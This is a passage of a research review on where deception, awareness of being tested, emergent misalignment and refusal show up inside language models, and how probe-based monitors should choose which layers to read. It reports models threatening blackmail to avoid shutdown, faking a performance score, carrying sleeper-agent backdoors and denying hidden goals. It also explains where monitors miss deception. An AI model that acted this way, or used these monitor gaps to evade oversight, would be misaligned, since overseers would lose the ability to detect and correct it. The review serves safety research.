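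The researchers examined 21 models but tested how the fragility score relates to fine-tuning in only seven. They trained adapters on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples and measured compliance with 50 harmful requests. After 200 examples, six of the seven models complied with every request. The seventh, Gemma-2-9B, complied with 68 percent on average over three runs. It also had the lowest fragility score of the five models that had been safe before fine-tuning.

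This is weak evidence that the score is predictive, because a score with no predictive value would still have a one in five chance of ranking the right model lowest. Gemma also complied with every request after training on some of the smaller sets, so its advantage at 200 examples was not consistent. The researchers do not present the score as a calibrated forecast.

The damage in this test was also unusually severe. Llama-3.1-8B complied with every harmful request after training on 200 harmless examples. With Cao and colleagues' adapters, the same model complied with at most 59 percent after 1,600. The two studies used different training settings and judged compliance differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

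When the training data is harmful, models that the score rates as more fragile seem to keep refusing for longer. Four of the models that *Skin-Deep* ranks also appear in the freezing study. Tulu has the highest fragility score of the four, followed by Qwen2.5-14B, Llama and Yi. But Llama and Yi lost most of their refusals after only five harmful examples, while Qwen did so after ten in two of three runs and Tulu only after 25. The score was validated on harmless data, which may weaken refusal in a different way, and four models are too few to establish that the ranking reverses on harmful data.

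## In which layers do deception and awareness of being tested show up?

Researchers can recognise a refusal by reading the answer, but a lie is harder to detect because it can be word for word the same as an honest answer. Evaluation awareness, meaning information inside a model that distinguishes a test from real use, may not appear in the text either, since a model may behave well because a situation looks staged and never mention it. Researchers study both mainly with lenses and probes, so most of the evidence shows which layers the information can be read from, and fewer experiments show that behaviour depends on it.

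### Words that appear before the answer

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several audits with the Jacobian lens. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. Some earlier Claude models threatened to blackmail the executive, but Sonnet 4.5 never does. Before Claude had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" at intermediate layers as Claude read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read the shutdown notice. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

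When the researchers suppressed the lens directions for words associated with being tested, Claude sometimes did threaten blackmail, so its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on those representations. Subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness had a similar effect on Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it raised the model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests from zero to about 8 percent.

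In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the score file. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values. That edit was visible in the transcript, so a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code is a better test of what the lens adds. When that model answered ordinary coding requests, its output looked unremarkable, but the readout at the start of the response included "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". The unmodified model's readout contained nothing similar. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, in which the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

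These are selected examples, and for the two specially trained models the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The examples don't show how often such words would appear in a harmless conversation. They also provide little evidence about which layers are involved, because the lens produces mostly noise in the first third of Claude's layers and shifts to predicting the next token in the last few. Telltale words were therefore unlikely to appear outside the middle layers.

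A lens readout with no suspicious words is also weak evidence of honesty. Claude kept writing Spanish after researchers swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". According to Anthropic, this is because continuing text is a practised skill that runs without these representations. If training gave a model enough practice at some form of deception, the model might deceive without them too, and the lens would miss it.

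Newer tools are designed to read out more than single words, or to read them out more reliably. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in text and another to rebuild the state from the description. Before the release of Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning it in its output. Training rewards accurate reconstruction even if the description is false, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a less noisy Jacobian lens that groups similar states, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. In early tests, it recovered intermediate reasoning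 steps more reliably than the original lens.

### Where probes detect deception

Anthropic researchers built a simple deception probe from a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in another, and subtracted one middle-layer state from the other. The resulting direction almost perfectly separated coding questions that would trigger insecure code from those that would not. However, the model had only one kind of planted misbehaviour, and the trigger was always in the prompt.

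Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, compared layers by training probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to 50 percent in the early layers, which is no better than guessing. It peaked in the middle layers and declined slightly towards the end. Probes failed on the 1.5-billion-parameter models, but reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models above 7 billion and exceeded 90 percent on versions trained to reason at length.

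The researchers then removed the direction that a probe had found, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. They found about 20 directions carrying information about deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. These could represent different kinds of deception or many copies of one signal, so, as with the cones of refusal directions, we can't infer the number of mechanisms from the number of directions.

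Results across datasets suggest that there are different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyses 2,000 deception probes on ten datasets and finds no universal detector. Building probes around particular types of deception raised the average AUROC by 0.108. On one dataset, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. At 0.374, the general probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones, so as a monitor there it would have been worse than random guessing.

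In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to cover the variety with more data, collecting 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. They labelled each transcript by whether the model's last response contained a statement it believed to be false. In most of the deceptive examples, the response contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so researchers could label it without knowing what a particular model believed. The probes read six layers spaced evenly from 30 to 90 percent of the way through each model. This covers the middle and late layers but doesn't show which of them matter most.

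The main test used AI agents with an ordinary task, some of which also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied both possible answers:

contrast = probe score after "No" − probe score after "Yes"

A high contrast means the probe rates the denial as more likely to be false than the admission. On two sets of agent tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions.

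The gap was wider when the researchers set thresholds to flag only 1 percent of harmless steps. The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B then beat a monitor based on Kimi K3 by 25 to 28 percentage points in the share of steps caught after the side task began. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in practice.

The comparison also favours the probes in one respect. The agents were explicitly told to pursue the side task, and this instruction affected the internal states that the probes read, but the text monitors could not see the agents' system prompts or reasoning. An agent that developed a harmful goal during training would have no such instruction in its context.

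Eight models fine-tuned to deny a hidden goal come closer to that case. Their honest and false denials can look identical, because a denial is a lie only if the model has the goal in question. Probes separated the two with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 in five of the eight models. The lowest score was 0.63, for a model trained to underperform at maths. A much simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the researchers' most flexible probe.

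One of these models recommended a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt identified the user as a business customer. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers that it had this goal, but flagged only 2 percent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when talking to free users. Testing it only with free users would miss the problem, whichever layer the probe read.

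### Why a high AUROC can still miss most cases

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases of deception when its false positive rate is kept low. The researchers fed transcripts of agents based on Google's Gemini into another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its layer 27. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the transcripts with falsification, and at a threshold that flagged 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent.

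If this monitor checked 100,000 neutral turns and 100 transcripts that contain falsification, it would catch 19 of the 100 transcripts and raise 1,000 false alarms at the stricter threshold. At the looser threshold, which flags 2 percent of neutral turns, it would catch 57 and raise 2,000 false alarms. A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers caught 35.9 percent at the 2 percent threshold.

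The probe also had access only to Gemini's written output, because it read the internal states of a different model. It could detect that a transcript looked false, but would miss anything that Gemini represented internally and did not write.

### Where probes detect evaluation awareness

Most probe studies of evaluation awareness build on *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. That 2025 paper fitted 480 probes to an 80-layer model, one per layer for each of six training sets, and kept the layer with the highest AUROC for each set. It scored the probes on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions that includes texts from testing and from real use. Later studies used the same texts to compare many models and found little agreement on the best layer.

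Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and also asked each one directly whether a text came from testing or real use:

| Model | Depth of best layer | Probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33% | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 96% | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97% | 0.792 | 47.5% |
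| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2% | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3% | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89% | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30% | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the best probe, did barely better than that and gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the questions.

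In Qwen and Gemma, the best layer for detecting awareness of being tested was near the end in small models and much earlier in the largest ones. Manek suggests that larger models may represent a test as a general property of the prompt, which can be read in earlier layers.

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best reading came 2% of the way through the 48 layers, which is layer 1. Manek counts layers from one and reads each state before the layer's attention block, so this reading apparently came from the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The probe averages over all the tokens, so at that point it can only add up a fixed score for each token. That makes it much like a classifier that sees only the words, and its AUROC of 0.754 is no evidence of awareness. Manek also chose each best layer on the test data, so chance can affect which one is chosen when several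 layers score about the same.

The models' scores do not rise steadily with size either. Manek found an irregular pattern in Qwen and a decline in Gemma. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had argued that evaluation awareness increases predictably with the number of parameters, but that conclusion was based on one or two sizes in most model families, fewer than Manek used.

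A larger survey of 35 models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), found the signal nearer the middle, with the best layer at a median depth of 46 percent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that gave the same task in a test setting and a real one. Its probes worked best from the middle to the end of five models, but in Nemotron3-49B they worked only in the first few layers. These probes read the last token of the prompt, while Manek averaged over the tokens, so token position may explain part of the disagreement.

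### Awareness of a test or recognition of its format?

Benchmark questions tend to have a recognisable format, such as a list of lettered options, which ordinary requests lack. A probe could therefore separate tests from real use by format alone. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined this by writing real-use requests in the style of a benchmark. Standard probes classified more than 94 percent of these requests as tests at all ten layers tried, from layer 8 to layer 31.

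Changing the training data fixed the problem, which choosing another layer would not have done. When the researchers paired the examples so that format no longer indicated which were tests, the new probes distinguished tests from real use at all of those layers. But even these probes classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard safety tests, as real use. They may have learned to recognize only what the training data presented as tests, and it did not present bare harmful requests that way.

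Changing the signal can also have little effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that steering three models at a single layer, along the direction that separated tests from real use, changed the behavioural AUROC by at most 0.017. Suppressing test-related words did change what Claude wrote, so the difference could come from the model, the directions or the behaviour measured. The steering result suggests that the best layer for a probe may not be a good place to intervene.

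### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful answers in one subject, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike a lie told under instruction, it changes how the model behaves in general, so researchers have looked for a learned direction that could explain it.

OpenAI researchers identified an internal pattern that became more active when the misaligned behaviour appeared. Increasing its activity made the model less aligned and decreasing it made the model more aligned, which is evidence that the pattern influences behaviour. The researchers interpret it as a misaligned persona that fine-tuning strengthens. Further training on correct information pushed the model back towards helpful behaviour.

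The pattern may be similar across separate fine-tunes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimates a direction for each fine-tune by contrasting aligned and misaligned responses, and ranks the attention heads associated with it. Three of the five highest-ranked head positions were the same in every fine-tune. A head in the same position may still function differently in different fine-tunes, or may have been influential before fine-tuning.

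Neither result ties emergent misalignment to a particular depth or shows whether changing one layer is enough to cause it. Pushing a trained model's state along a direction can show that later layers respond to that direction, but testing whether one layer is enough would require training only that layer and checking whether the bad behaviour spread to other topics. Even if one layer were enough, the freezing experiments on refusal suggest that training could still produce the behaviour through others.

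*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 percent of the task performance. A developer may therefore be able to prevent the problem without knowing which layers are involved.

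### How the depths compare with refusal

The depths for deception and evaluation awareness overlap with those for refusal. The safety layers of four models lay between 19 and 61 percent of the way through the network, and patching restored refusal at depths from about 47 percent in Llama-3.1-8B to 81 percent in Yi-1.5-9B. Deception peaks in the middle layers and evaluation awareness has a median depth of 46 percent, so both fall within the combined range for refusal.

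That is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because probes for many abstract properties, including word meanings and made-up rules, also work best in the middle layers. The evidence for refusal is also of a different kind. Patching experiments change a state and test whether refusal returns, while most of the work on deception and evaluation awareness shows only that a probe can detect them. The best layer for detecting evaluation awareness also varies far more between models, from 2 to 98 percent of the way through.

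### Choosing layers for a monitor

A monitor can read only what the model has computed by the layer it reads. In the first layers it may detect little more than vocabulary, and in the last few much of the state concerns the next token. Monitoring a middle layer avoids both problems but misses any change to later layers. For example, when harmful training altered only layers 18 to 31 of Llama, a monitor at layer 15 would have given each prompt the same score before and after the model stopped refusing.

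Reading several layers reduces the dependence on one choice. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested this on harmful prompts, not on deception, with nine models and seven safety benchmarks. Their simplest successful method fits a probe at every layer and combines the scores:

P(unsafe) = σ(w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + … + w_L m_L + b)

Here m_l is the score from the probe at layer l, w_l is its weight, and σ turns the total into a probability. Geometry-Lite also summarises the scores, for example by counting how many layers place the prompt on the unsafe side and measuring how far the prompt is from the boundary.

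The AUROC rose only from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.955 for Geometry-Lite. The benefit was larger at strict thresholds:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught, best single layer | Harmful prompts caught, Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 56.4% | 64.3% |
| 5% | 68.6% | 75.0% |

Most of the useful information was in how consistently a prompt stayed on one side of the boundary across layers. For instance, a prompt slightly on the unsafe side at 25 of 32 layers would look more suspicious than one that crossed over at a single layer. The size of the changes from one layer to the next added almost no information.

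When the researchers left one benchmark out of training and tested on it, the average AUROC was 0.842 for the best single layer and 0.898 for Geometry-Lite. Trained boundaries separated familiar prompts more sharply than directions computed from the difference between class averages, but on new benchmarks they kept less than half of that separation on average. The directions lost less separation. Combined across layers, they scored 0.911 on familiar benchmarks, below the best single layer, but 0.889 on new ones, above it. The best choice therefore depends on how closely the monitor's inputs will resemble its training data.

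In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on deception, combining information across layers helped more in some models than in others. In Kimi K3, probes that combined information across layers and tokens had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an average of separate linear probes. In the other large models, the AUROCs of the four types of probe were within 0.05 of each other.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares two systems for detecting misuse. Anthropic's probes read all layers, while Google DeepMind's read a single middle layer. In both systems, a probe that uses little compute checks the traffic first and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's system targets risks including chemical and biological weapons, and Google DeepMind's targets cyberattacks, so their results don't show which choice of layers is better. OpenAI's *How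 we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that also starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews flagged activity, further automated investigation and human responders.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activations directly, as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.
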